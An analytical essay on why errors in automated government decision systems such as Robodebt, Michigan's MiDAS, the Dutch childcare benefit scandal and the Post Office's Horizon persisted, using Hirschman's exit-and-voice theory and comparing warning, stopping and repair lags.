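# Why automated decision errors persist in public agencies that people cannot leave

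## Automated decisions and agencies that people cannot leave

An automated decision is one that a computer system makes wholly or mainly by itself. The system may follow fixed rules or use machine learning, in which a program derives rules from past data. Governments use such systems to calculate benefit payments, match tax records, flag suspected fraud and process visa applications. In four cases, serious errors continued long after the first warnings. Robodebt in Australia raised false welfare debts. MiDAS, in the US state of Michigan, made false findings of fraud against unemployed people. The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay their childcare benefit. Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software, showed shortfalls in branch accounts that did not exist.

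Most of the people affected by these errors could not go to another agency. A supermarket that overcharges a shopper loses money if the shopper goes elsewhere, but someone who receives a false debt notice from a welfare office still needs that office. The errors may have lasted because people could not leave, but this is a hypothesis, and the theory behind it could also support the opposite conclusion.

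### Exit, voice and the Nigerian railways

The economist Albert Hirschman developed the theory in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which examines how firms, organisations and states recover when their performance slips. He argued that people who are unhappy with an organisation can respond in two ways. Exit means leaving for another provider or doing without. Voice means trying to change the provider by complaining, appealing, suing, voting or campaigning. Loyalty is the attachment that stops people from leaving immediately and so gives voice time to work. Hirschman's biographer Jeremy Adelman, in *Listen Closely*, calls loyalty the weakest of the three concepts. It also matters least for public agencies that people cannot leave, because they must deal with a tax office, for example, whether or not they feel attached to it.

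Exit works by reducing revenue. When quality falls, some customers leave, and managers who see revenue drop look for the cause. Hirschman noticed that this works best when some customers are alert and others inert. The alert ones leave, which warns managers of the problem, while the inert ones keep paying, which keeps the firm in business until the problem is fixed. Managers would learn nothing if nobody reacted, and the firm would collapse before anyone could fix the problem if everybody left at once.

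A lost sale also gives a manager little information, since it shows that something is wrong but not what. In a follow-up essay to *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1980) contrasted the detail that voice supplies with "the bareness and blankness of silent exit". He added that exit can fail even to signal that there is a problem. Where several suppliers are equally poor, dissatisfied customers move among them, and each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones. Voice is usually harder than exit, though, because it takes time, effort and sometimes money. And because everyone benefits from a better policy once it exists, each person has a reason to leave the work to others.

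Hirschman built the argument on a case in which exit had failed. He had visited Nigeria in the 1960s for a study of World Bank projects, and Adelman describes field notes full of farmers' complaints about freight rates. The state railway carried groundnuts some 800 miles from the north of the country to the ports. Its service was poor, and competition from lorries did not force it to improve, contrary to what standard economics predicted. The shippers who minded the poor service most, and who would otherwise have complained the most, moved to the lorries. The lost revenue did not trouble the railway's managers much, because they could count on the treasury to cover it.

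Hirschman called such an organisation a "lazy monopoly". It performs poorly rather than exploiting its customers for profit, as a textbook monopolist does, and it benefits from a little competition because the customers most likely to cause trouble leave for competitors.

On this reasoning, preventing people from leaving might help, because the demanding customers would have to stay. Hirschman found that some defenders of Britain's National Health Service reasoned the same way. They opposed extending its cheap medicines and laboratory tests to private patients because they wanted educated, vocal middle-class people to stay in the service as its critics. He also expected that people with nowhere else to go would use voice with special energy. His example was the wing of the US Democratic Party furthest from the centre, which had no other party to turn to and still secured the 1972 presidential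 nomination for George McGovern.

But he also gave examples of the opposite. Adelman retells one that Hirschman took from the eighteenth-century economist James Steuart: predatory European rulers learned to honour their debts once bankers could move their money abroad, because that threat gave the bankers' complaints weight. So a closed exit may make voice louder or easier to ignore, depending on who is shut in and what they can do to the people in charge.

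### Captive agencies

A captive agency is a public body whose decisions bind people who have no other provider to turn to. Benefits, tax and immigration offices are examples, since no other office pays the state pension and no other ministry grants residence permits. "Captive" here describes the public, and the term is unrelated to "regulatory capture", in which an industry comes to control its regulator.

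*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the political scientist Michael Lipsky, is the classic account of agencies that people cannot leave. It covers schools, welfare offices, police forces and other agencies that deal with the public face to face. Lipsky called their clients "nonvoluntary", a term he did not limit to people under arrest. A welfare applicant chooses to apply, but hardly freely if she has no other income. Clients may also have to rely on a public agency because they cannot afford a private alternative, such as a private doctor or lawyer. The poorer people are, the more of these agencies they depend on at once.

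Lipsky concluded from this that clients who cannot leave cannot discipline the agency, which usually has nothing to lose by failing them. Demand for its services exceeds supply, so if one person gives up in disgust, another takes their place. Sometimes the agency even gains when a client gives up. Lipsky observed that American welfare offices were criticized for having too many clients, even though they reached less than half of the eligible population, which would count as a colossal failure in another field. Agencies do try to manage complaints and avoid a reputation for being difficult, but Lipsky argued that managing complaints successfully "is a far cry from changing policy".

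Lipsky had some evidence that people are treated worse because they cannot leave, and not only because of bureaucracy or class prejudice. Doctors in private practice also neglected patients where doctors were scarce, and became much more attentive once patients had alternatives. This is suggestive, but it concerns how attentively a professional treats the person in the room, not whether an agency repairs a faulty rule. Tying an agency's revenue to the number of people it serves also does not always make it respond when they leave. Lipsky reported that city schools in the United States were funded according to attendance, yet losing pupils usually had little effect on what the schools did. Their officials fought for budgets in local politics instead.

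Captive clients have a little power in his account. A social worker needs a client's cooperation to settle a case, and a client who withholds it can force a time-consuming appeal. Automation weakens this power. A program that calculates a debt from records the agency already has requires far less from the person who will owe it, and there may be no official whose work that person can make harder.

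Agencies that people cannot leave also differ in whom they serve. A tax office deals with nearly everybody, including people with accountants and lawyers. Benefits offices deal mostly with people who have little money, and immigration offices with people who mostly cannot vote in the country whose officials are judging them. The argument for locking the vocal middle class into the health service therefore applies fairly well to tax offices but rather poorly to benefits offices, where the people best placed to complain were never clients.

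### Who pays, who is served and who is harmed

In a shop, the same person pays for the goods, receives them and suffers if they are faulty. With a public agency, these are often different people, which explains why the agency faces so few consequences for treating people badly.

In *Co-Production, Interdependence and Publicness*, Alford (2015) distinguishes several roles that a public agency's clients can have. Some are paying customers, much as in business. Others are beneficiaries, such as welfare recipients and public housing tenants, who pay nothing directly for at least part of what they receive. "Obligatees", such as prisoners, have the service imposed on them. One person may have more than one of these roles. Alford distinguishes all of them from the citizenry, which benefits collectively from an agency's work and expresses its wishes through democratic politics.

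In a system that raises benefit debts, taxpayers fund the agency, claimants receive its payments, and the people harmed are those who get a false debt notice. They may be a minority of claimants, and may include people who stopped claiming years before. Claimants who are paid correctly have no reason to notice that anything is wrong, and neither do taxpayers. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the public inquiry into the Australian case, began its 57 recommendations by urging the benefits agency to design its processes with emphasis on the people it serves, which few shops need to be told because their customers can leave.

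A legislature sets the benefits office's budget, so the office loses no income when it wrongs a claimant. Tax offices do bring in money, but their budgets do not depend on how well they serve taxpayers either. When the US tax agency, the IRS (2020), announced a report by its National Taxpayer Advocate, an official who represents taxpayers within the agency, it quoted her complaint that federal budget rules count what the agency spends but not the revenue that the spending generates. She argued that the agency could not afford the quality of service taxpayers deserve. The agency therefore does not get a larger budget on the grounds that better service would pay for itself.

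Immigration applicants often pay the agency that serves them, but they cannot take their fees to a competitor if they dislike the service. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS)*, the US immigration agency funds itself largely from applicants' fees, and money from Congress typically makes up less than 5% of its budget. The agency ruled on applications and petitions for more than 10 million immigration benefits in the 2023 fiscal year. Applicants' closest alternative is to pay it extra for a faster decision, and those payments make up a growing share of its revenue. Such fee income depends far more on how many people want to live in the country than on how well officials treat them.

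People who pay fees to an agency they cannot leave have little of a customer's power, and the fees can even give the agency a reason to resist redress. In Britain, David Bolt (2019), then the independent inspector of borders and immigration, reported that the Home Office had not accepted his recommendation on refunding the "benefits" element of its fees, which are high for nationality and settlement applications. The department offered to consider it in the next government-wide spending review. Bolt replied that this was a question of basic fairness and should not have to wait for talks with the Treasury about future funding.

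### Fixed rules and repeated errors

Automated decision-making predates the artificial intelligence that the term now suggests. *Automated decision-making*, a chapter of an Australian Senate committee report, cites the national ombudsman's guide, in which the term also covers traditional rule-based systems, such as one that calculates a rate of payment from a formula.

Robodebt was this older kind of system. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* reports that the government had hoped to use AI and consulted Data61, the data science arm of the national research organisation, which warned that the quality of the data might make the method impossible. Officials ruled AI out and used ordinary automation. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission describing the result as a set of business rules with "no ability to move outside of specific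 and defined action". In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun also notes that it was not technically an AI system. Horizon was accounting software, and MiDAS applied fixed rules to employment and benefit records. Only the Dutch case involved a model that learned from past data, which helped choose whose claims officials would check.

Simple rules are enough to do large-scale harm. If a clerk mistypes a figure, correcting that one file fixes the mistake. A systemic error is a fault in a rule, a data source or a program that repeats across many cases. The Royal Commission observed, in a passage quoted by CDOTrends, that the coded rules would stay in place until a human changed them. One change can stop all the future wrong decisions that such a fault would cause, but somebody first has to recognise that the cases share a cause.

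Income averaging, the method at the centre of Robodebt, shows why that is hard. It spreads a person's annual earnings evenly over the year to infer what they earned each fortnight. For example, a shop worker earns 1,000 dollars a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefit for the remaining 13. Her tax record shows only the annual total of 13,000 dollars. The program divides this by 26 and attributes 500 dollars to every fortnight, including those in which she truthfully reported earning nothing, so it calculates an overpayment that never happened. The same calculation is correct for a neighbour who earned the same wage all year, so an official who checked only the neighbour's file would find no error.

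Systemic errors have three main sources, and each calls for a different kind of detective.

In a **wrong-law** error, the program does what its designers intended, but the law does not permit it, so testing the software will find no fault. One common form is a fixed rule where the statute requires judgement. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which advises Australian officials on drafting bills, gives examples such as whether a person has made "reasonable efforts". It warns that Senate committees will ask whether a system inflexibly applies predetermined criteria to decisions that should depend on the merits of each case. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government* counted 46 instances of Australian primary legislation that authorised automated decisions, some with safeguards and some with little beyond the permission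 itself. Robodebt was unlawful, as the Royal Commission found in 2023. Australia still lacked a general legal framework for automated decisions in September 2026, when Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) attempted to supply one.

**Wrong data.** Even when the rule is lawful and the code works correctly, the records may be false, out of date, or attached to the wrong person. Accurate records can also be unsuitable, such as an annual income figure used where the law requires income for a particular fortnight. The person affected is often the first to notice the error, if she can see which record the agency used.

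Some errors occur because a bug or a faulty connection between systems makes the program depart from the rule that officials meant it to apply. An outsider sees only a wrong number, and finding the cause requires access to the software and its logs.

One scheme can combine these. Income averaging misused data and was also an unlawful basis for raising debts, so either a data specialist or a lawyer could have caught the error.

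### Four channels of correction

Four things might end such an error: people leaving, complaints, appeals and court cases, and audits. Leaving works only if another provider exists and the managers who could fix the error lose something they value when people go. Users of the Nigerian railway had another provider, but its managers lost nothing they valued when people left.

Complaints can correct automated errors only if people can tell that a decision is wrong, and if staff treat similar complaints as evidence about the system and have some reason to act on it. Even the first condition is hard to meet. According to *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*, a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, the Robodebt letters did not explain the basis of the debts, so recipients could not assess whether a debt was wrong or unlawful and could challenge it only with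 great difficulty.

Appeals and court cases can correct an error for everyone it affects only if someone has the time and nerve to bring one and the agency applies the ruling to everyone in the same position. A tribunal conducting merits review decides the facts and law of one case afresh, while a court conducting judicial review can rule on whether a whole scheme is lawful.

Audits can begin before a victim works out what happened. They include investigations by an ombudsman, an independent official who examines complaints about public bodies and can usually recommend action but not order it. Audits need access to the rules, data, code and legal advice behind the decisions, and someone with the power to make the agency act on the findings.

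## How long the known errors lasted

To judge whether any of these channels worked, an overseer has to know when an error began, when somebody noticed it and when it stopped. News reports and inquiries often give a single span of years for a whole scandal, which combines the time before anyone understood the fault with the time the agency carried on after people understood it.

### Four dates and three lags

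The first harm is the earliest wrong decision that deprives somebody of money, a benefit or their liberty. It may happen in a pilot, well before the official launch. The first credible warning comes when someone with relevant knowledge identifies the fault, or a pattern of cases that points to it, and tells a person who could act. Examples are a lawyer's opinion that the method breaches the statute and an engineer's finding that the software miscounts. A single complaint that a debt is wrong is not enough, because every debt system attracts complaints and some are mistaken. The third date is when the agency stops making new wrong decisions, and the fourth, repair, is when it has corrected the old ones and paid redress.

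The warning lag is the time from the first harm to the first credible warning. The stopping lag is the time from that warning until the agency stops making new wrong decisions. The repair lag is the time from then until the agency has corrected the earlier decisions and provided redress.

A long warning lag suggests that the fault was hard to see, while a long stopping lag is more damning because someone had already pointed out the problem. The exit hypothesis mainly concerns the stopping lag, since departing customers would have given managers a reason to act on a warning they already had.

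The measured lags depend on whether internal or public warnings are used. Internal warnings usually come earlier and show what officials could have known, whereas public warnings show when outsiders could start to apply pressure. There is nothing to stop until harm occurs, so if a warning comes first, the warning lag is set to zero and the stopping lag is counted from the first harm.

### Robodebt

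Australia's benefits agency had matched its records against tax data for years before Robodebt, treating a mismatch as a reason to investigate. According to *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), the computer found discrepancies, and a compliance officer then reviewed the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. The officer often asked the claimant and the employer for more information.

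Under Robodebt, a mismatch between two income figures was enough to raise a debt. The program averaged the income employers had reported to the tax office and compared the average with what the person had declared for each fortnight. If the figures differed, the agency told the person to explain. If she did not reply, or her explanation did not satisfy the agency, it assumed it had overpaid her and raised a debt. It also assumed she was at fault and added a 10% "recovery fee". It then took the money from her current benefits or, if she had left the system, demanded a repayment arrangement. Debt collectors pursued people who did not respond, and the agency often seized their tax refunds. In most cases the whole process ran online without an official involved.

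The Robodebt scheme moved the burden of proof to the people with the least access to the evidence. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme noted that the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, so some people had to account for fortnights they had worked about five years before it began.

A worked example shows the size of the error. A woman earns 13,000 dollars in a year, all of it in 10 fortnights at 1,300 dollars each, and claims no benefit while she is working. In the other 16 fortnights she has no job and receives benefit. As in the shop worker's case, averaging gives 500 dollars a fortnight. Suppose, as a simplified rule, that a claimant loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar she earns above 150 dollars a fortnight. Then:

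- The apparent overpayment is (500 − 150) × 0.5 = 175 dollars a fortnight.
- Over the 16 fortnights on benefit it comes to 16 × 175 = 2,800 dollars.
- The 10% fee adds 280 dollars, for a total demand of 3,080 dollars.

She owes nothing. The real income tests had more steps and varied between payments, but they produced false debts in the same way.

Averaging does not always produce a debt. Suppose instead that the woman stays enrolled all year and that the full benefit is 500 dollars a fortnight. In each fortnight when she earns 1,300 dollars, the rule would take 575 dollars, more than the whole payment, so she loses 500. Over 10 such fortnights she correctly loses 5,000 dollars. Averaging gives a reduction of 26 × 175 = 4,550 dollars, so the program calculates no overpayment. But if she earns the same 13,000 dollars in only five fortnights, she correctly loses 2,500 dollars, and the program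 still calculates 4,550. She then has a false debt of 2,050 dollars, even though she reported every dollar on time.

The error therefore fell on people whose pay came in bursts or who moved on and off benefit, such as students and casual workers.

Kyrou, a judge who then headed the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, explained that the scheme was unlawful because the law allowed averaging only as a last resort in very rare circumstances, and nothing justified the recovery fee. Officials had received the first credible warning in December 2014, before the scheme harmed anyone, when in-house lawyers told them that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation.

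Sources differ on when the scheme started and ended. The Royal Commission starts with the pilot in April 2015, while Kyrou dates the online system's general use from September 2016. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts *solely* on averaged income, but Kyrou gives June 2020 as the final termination. The announcement did not cover debts based partly on averaging and partly on other evidence, all of which the government also reduced to zero in 2020. The scheme lasted 38 months from the general launch to the announcement, or 62 months from the pilot to the final termination. The most useful measure of the stopping lag is the 55 months from the pilot to the announcement, though it may miss some later wrong decisions.

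Someone who doesn't count private legal advice as a warning could start from the heavy public criticism at the end of 2016. This gives a warning lag of about 20 months and a stopping lag of about 35. Even by this more generous measure, the agency kept raising unlawful debts for almost three years after the problem was widely known across the country.

When the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in June 2021, the judge said the government had claimed at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people. It had collected about 751 million dollars of this from about 381,000 of them.

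### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency went further than Australia's and accused people of fraud. Its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) began operating in October 2013 and compared claims with employers' records to find discrepancies. The program created some of these discrepancies itself, because employers reported wages by the quarter and it could spread them evenly over the 13 weeks. A worker who earned 800 dollars a week for six weeks and then lost her job would appear to be earning about 370 dollars a week while claiming benefits.

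A discrepancy triggered a multiple-choice questionnaire, which included a question about whether the claimant had intentionally given false information to obtain benefits. Claimants had about ten days to respond. The agency often put the questions in an online account that people had no reason to open once they had found work and stopped claiming. If they did not answer, the program determined that they had committed fraud.

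This was a legal mistake as well as an arithmetic one. An overpayment can occur because an employer reports late or a claimant misreads a form, but fraud requires intent, and MiDAS inferred intent when claimants did not respond. After a fraud finding, Michigan could demand the original money plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, so a supposed overpayment of 1,000 dollars could become a debt of 5,000 dollars before interest.

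Carr estimates in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015, with an error rate of 93%. The state garnished wages and took tax refunds, and some people lost their homes or went bankrupt. When claimants challenged the accusations, their lawyers found that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence to support the accusations.

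The agency stopped the fully automatic findings in August 2015, after about 22 months. Carr writes that it acted after years of public criticism, but the system had run for less than two years. There was certainly a public warning by April 2015, when claimants and their supporters sued in federal court, and lawyers who handled individual appeals had seen the pattern before that. So the first warning came at most about 18 months after the system started, and the agency took at least four months to stop after that warning.

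Repair took far longer. A Michigan court approved a class settlement only in late January 2024, almost eight and a half years after the automatic findings ended. Carr reports that it provided 20 million dollars for about 3,000 people. The state had already reimbursed some people for lost benefits, and the settlement dealt with the further damage. MiDAS had accused more than ten times as many people as the class included.

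### The Dutch childcare benefit

The Dutch state pays parents part of their childcare costs in advance, through the tax authority, and settles the account after the year ends. Parents have to pay the rest themselves. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to give applications a risk score, and officials examined those that scored highest. The model did not turn small mistakes into ruinous debts, but one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this was discriminatory.

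The damage came from what officials did after they selected parents for a check. They required parents to prove their costs in detail, and if a document was missing or a parent had not paid her full share, they reclaimed the entire benefit for the year. Suppose that childcare cost 12,000 euros, of which the state paid 10,000 and the parent was supposed to pay 2,000. If she paid only 1,500, the authority would have demanded all 10,000 euros back over a shortfall of 500.

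The authority also acted against parents as a group. When investigators suspected a childminding agency of fraud, it stopped payments to parents who used the agency before it had established what each parent had done. Officials could then label a parent as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which meant the parent could not get an ordinary repayment plan. A better risk model would have changed which families went through this process without making it fair.

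The start of the Dutch errors is hard to date because the redress scheme covers benefit years from 2005, whereas accounts of the algorithm start in 2013. Some parents and their lawyers objected early, but a clear internal warning came in March 2017, when a legal adviser in the tax authority wrote in a memo that it had acted wrongly in one of the group investigations and should compensate the parents. The national ombudsman publicly criticized the same investigation that August. The authority abandoned the all-or-nothing rule in October 2019, after the country's highest administrative court changed its interpretation of the law. This was about 31 months after the internal memo and 26 months after the ombudsman's report.

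The warning lag is much less certain. It was about 12 years for a parent whose trouble began in 2005, or about four years if measured from the model's introduction. The longer figure suits the debts better because the rule that produced them did not depend on the model.

A parliamentary committee called the treatment of parents an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. By 2025 the authorities had recognized more than 40,000 parents as victims. Each was entitled to at least 30,000 euros, so the total would be at least 1.2 billion euros before any larger individual awards. The compensation work was still unfinished that year.

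### Horizon

The Post Office fits the idea of a captive agency less well. It is a company owned by the British state, and its Horizon system harmed the people who ran and staffed its branches, not its customers. Most were postmasters, who ran branches under contract, often together with a small shop. Others worked for postmasters or in branches that the Post Office ran itself. Postmasters could resign, and some did after repeatedly paying for losses that had never occurred. But many had bought into a branch expecting it to support them until retirement, and they did not get their money back by resigning.

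Horizon, the Post Office's computer system, recorded each sale and cash transfer and calculated what the branch should hold. If the postmaster counted less, there was an apparent shortfall. The Post Office, not the computer, then decided whether to demand payment, suspend the postmaster or prosecute, and it treated Horizon's figure as proof. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), the company insisted in each case that the losses were real and the data wholly reliable.

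Some of the faults were mundane. *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), part of a judge's ruling on a group lawsuit, explains how several of them worked. One affected postmasters who sent cash from a main branch to a part-time "outreach" branch, such as a van or a village hall. If Horizon logged the user out during the process, it could leave the transfer on a list of incomplete tasks. When the user logged back in, the screen still accepted the "enter" key, and each press recorded the transfer again. At Dalmellington in 2015, a postmaster tried to move 8,000 pounds, pressed "enter" three more times and ended up with a recorded transfer of 32,000 pounds, 24,000 more than was actually sent.

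In the records, this looked the same as a person entering the same transfer several times by accident. Fujitsu, the company that supplied Horizon, later found 112 possible instances over about five years, 65 of them in the first year. Staff or postmasters had corrected 108 of the 112 at the time. The Post Office relied on that figure in its defence, and it does show that most of the affected accounts were put right. But the two companies had corrected individual accounts for years without finding the cause, and Fraser accepted the claimants' reply that neither had known there was a bug until late 2015.

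An organisation can come close to discovering an error and still miss it, as happened with another Horizon fault. At the end of 2010, some branches deleted a "stock unit", a subdivision of their accounts. A later change in how Horizon archived data left a few old records in place. When the same accounting period came round a year later, the program used the old figures again, affecting 14 branches. One had an apparent loss of 9,799.88 pounds, and another had a gain of 3,100 pounds.

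The two branches with the largest discrepancies reported them. The Post Office wrote off the amounts but did not ask Fujitsu to investigate, and the problem came back the next year. This time a branch's report reached Fujitsu, on 25 February 2013, and its engineers found the root cause by 28 February. The problem had gone uninvestigated for a year, and the correction took another eight months to reach every branch.

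A third bug, named after the Callendar Square branch, could record a cash transfer within a branch twice because the branch's computers failed to copy data to each other properly. The Post Office argued that the bug ended in 2006, when the supplier produced a fix. Fraser found that its effects lasted until 2010, when Horizon stopped using the underlying software. In February 2006 a Fujitsu employee wrote that the problem had been "around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks".

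Horizon processed about six million transactions a day, so an error affecting one in a million would occur about six times daily. Fraser's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists errors under 29 headings, with dates from 1999 to 2018. Several headings cover errors that did not affect branch accounts, so the list does not represent 29 separate sources of false debt.

#### When Horizon's errors began and ended

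The relevant start date for Horizon is about September 1999, when the Post Office began installing it across its network. A version of the project ran in a few branches in 1996, but it was part of an abandoned scheme for paying welfare benefits by card. When the rollout began, some Fujitsu employees already knew that Horizon could show false losses. Postmasters began complaining almost immediately, so the warning lag was close to zero, at least for the supplier.

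The legal advice on Robodebt dates from December 2014, but nobody can yet say as precisely when the Post Office's own managers received a credible warning. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry concluded that a number of senior and junior employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make such errors, but it has reserved the supporting evidence for later volumes. Williams (2026) wrote in July, in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, that the remaining five volumes would come out together and were still some months away. They had not appeared by the beginning of December 2026.

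Several end dates are possible. The Post Office prosecuted people in England and Wales from 2000 until autumn 2013. Public prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland continued for some years afterwards, which may explain why The Independent dates the wrongful convictions from 1999 to 2015. Neither end date applies to the Post Office's demands for money under its contracts, which the inquiry describes as continuing throughout the period since the system was introduced. December 2019, when Fraser ruled on the software, is a more cautious end date for those demands, but it is not proven. Williams began the inquiry assuming that the current version of the software was much more robust, and has since said that the evidence may not fully justify this assumption.

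The Post Office took about 14 years to stop its prosecutions and at least 20 to stop its contractual demands, assuming the demands ended no earlier than the court's ruling.

The number of victims also depends on what one counts. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Categories of persons affected* estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people on the basis of Horizon evidence, and that another 50 to 60 were prosecuted but not convicted. The Post Office suspended thousands more. *Quashed convictions management information* (2025) counts 944 records of people in England and Wales who may have been convicted, 40 of which lacked enough information for officials to trace a conviction. The Scottish Government's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences (Scotland) Act 2024 implementation* identifies 64 quashed convictions in Scotland. Families attribute 13 suicides to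 Horizon. Williams could not establish the cause in every case but considered the connection a real possibility.

Redress started slowly and remains incomplete. Courts quashed the first convictions in December 2020 and eventually overturned 111, according to *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report* (Williams). Parliament quashed the remaining eligible convictions in England and Wales by statute in May 2024. The British business department's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026) records payments of about 1.67 billion pounds to more than 13,300 claimants. According to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* (2026), the total had passed 1.7 billion pounds by late October and 87% of claims had been settled. People whom the Post Office had wrongly prosecuted had until the following summer to apply.

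### Comparing the lags

A more recent case is Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, an automated system that penalizes unemployed people who miss required activities. It kept cancelling payments automatically after the law began to require a judgement about each person's circumstances.

| Case | Warning lag | Stopping lag | Repair lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | None: legal advice in December 2014 preceded the April 2015 pilot | About 55 months, to November 2019 | About 8 months to the first refunds; 19 months to approval of the first class settlement |
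| MiDAS | At most 18 months, from October 2013 to April 2015 | At least 4 months, to August 2015 | About 8 years and 5 months to approval of the class settlement in January 2024 |
| Dutch childcare benefit | About 12 years from 2005, or 4 from the model's introduction in 2013 | About 31 months, from March 2017 to October 2019 | More than 5 years; unfinished in 2025 |
| Horizon | Close to zero for Fujitsu; not yet clear for Post Office managers | About 14 years for Post Office prosecutions; at least 20 for contractual demands | Unfinished 13 years after those prosecutions ended |
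| Targeted Compliance Framework | Part of a combined 27 months, from April 2022 to July 2024 | The rest of the 27 months | At least a year; unfinished in mid-2025 |

The agencies failed at different stages. In the Robodebt and Horizon cases, somebody recognized the problem before it hurt anyone, so better detection alone would not have prevented the harm. The Dutch parents waited years for an official to put their problem in writing. Michigan stopped its system relatively quickly, but took several times as long as the system had run to settle with the people it had accused. A single duration for each scandal would make Michigan's agency seem either the best of the group or one of the worst, depending on whether it included the time spent repairing the harm.

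A short lag can also harm more people than a long one. MiDAS wrongly accused around 1,800 people a month on Carr's estimate, and Robodebt had an average of nearly 8,000 victims a month over the 55 months. Convictions based on Horizon averaged about six a month over 14 years. A conviction does far more harm than a false debt, so the figures are not equivalent, but they show why an extra month matters so much when a program makes the decisions and no official has to open the file.

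The simplest version of the exit hypothesis does not account for this variation. Neither unemployed people in Michigan nor Australians subject to Robodebt could take their claims to another agency, yet Michigan's automatic fraud findings lasted 22 months and Robodebt lasted 55. Because the lack of exit was common to both, it cannot explain the difference. It could still explain why neither agency stopped at once, or strengthen other causes of delay. Horizon complicates matters further, because it lasted longest even though its victims had at least a formal right to leave.

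These cases are also a biased sample. Researchers and journalists study them because the errors lasted long enough, or hurt enough people, to become scandals. If a benefits office corrects a faulty formula within days, the error will probably not lead to a royal commission, and it will not appear in a comparison like this one. The five sets of dates show how long errors can last in public bodies, but not how long they usually last or whether similar errors would end sooner in organisations whose customers can leave.

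## What changes when people can leave

The Michigan and Australian cases cannot show what effect leaving would have had, because nobody in either case could leave. It is more useful to look at companies that deal with the public, and at agencies that people cannot leave but that still ended an error quickly.

In Hirschman's theory, when customers leave, revenue falls and managers look for the cause. This can correct a faulty program only if the people harmed are customers, because a firm loses no sales when it upsets people who never paid it. Customers also have to notice the harm, and few people leave over a charge they believe is correct. Finally, they need a better alternative, because if every competitor has bought the same faulty software, customers who leave will meet the same error again.

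### Why a government might ignore people who cannot leave

Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) turned Hirschman's ideas into a small game in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*. A government takes something worth 1 from a citizen. She can leave, put up with it, or complain, which reduces the value of whatever she ends up with by *c*. If she complains, the government either gives back what it took or ignores her, and if it ignores her she can still leave or stay. Staying without getting it back is worth 0 to her, and leaving is worth *E*. Her staying is worth *L* to the government.

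The outcome depends on what she would do if the government ignored her:

- If *E* is below 0, she stays. The government gets 1 + *L* by ignoring her and only *L* by giving in, so it ignores her however much it values her.
- If *E* is above 0, she leaves. The government then gets 1 by ignoring her and *L* by giving in, so it gives in when *L* is greater than 1.

A citizen who can tell that the government will ignore her complaint will not make one, because she would lose *c* and gain nothing. The model therefore predicts that the government will neglect people who cannot leave and that they will not complain, so an agency that receives few complaints could still be making many mistakes.

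In the model, the government knows exactly what it has done and gains whatever the citizen loses. Neither is necessarily true of an automated error. Officials may not know that a program is wrong until somebody tells them, and they may not want to stop a payment that someone is entitled to. Citizens in the model have also already organised, although having no way out can itself be a reason to organise. If a government multiplies the price of water by five, people have a strong reason to protest together because nobody can do without water. If the better-off can drill their own wells, the protest loses some of its most likely leaders. On this view, the worst situation is one where only some people can leave and the rest are too few or too weak to make themselves heard, which is close to what happened on the Nigerian railway.

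### When a firm pays for its own mistake

The American property company Zillow began buying houses for cash in 2018, to renovate and resell them. It based its offers on an algorithm and its pricing analysts' judgement. On 2 November 2021, about two weeks after pausing new purchases, it announced that it would close the house-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. Zillow (2021) reported a write-down of about 304 million dollars on houses it had bought for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another 240 to 265 million dollars in the following quarter.

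This was quick compared with Robodebt or Horizon, but customers had not left. Sellers who are offered too much have good reason to accept. Revenue from the home-buying business rose from $186 million in the third quarter of 2020 to $1.17 billion a year later, so the error would have looked like success to anyone watching sales. The losses appeared when Zillow had to find buyers for the houses. If Zillow had been offering too little, sellers would have refused and managers would have seen purchases fall, as Hirschman's theory predicts.

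The algorithm may also have been only part of the problem. Shareholders have sued, alleging that managers who wanted to catch up with competitors raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%, in an effort called Project Ketchup, and that purchases more than doubled in a single quarter (court rulings attached to Zillow's US Supreme Court petition, Zillow, 2026). Zillow publicly credited better pricing models and strong demand. No court has decided whether the allegations are true, and Real Estate News (2026) reported in August that Zillow was still asking the Supreme Court to hear the case.

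So Zillow is poor evidence for the effect of exit, and better evidence for the simpler claim that managers act sooner when their own organisation bears the losses from an error.

### Private companies that people cannot leave

Credit reporting companies are privately owned but do not correct their errors quickly, so private ownership alone is not enough. They collect records of most American adults' debts and payments and sell them to lenders, landlords and employers. The people in the files are not the customers, and they cannot opt out (ProPublica, 2026). Tenant screening works the same way, because the landlord chooses the screening company and the applicant has to accept its report. Health insurance falls in between. Policyholders can in principle change insurers, but in the United States their employer has often chosen the plan, and they may learn how the insurer treats claims only when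 they are already ill.

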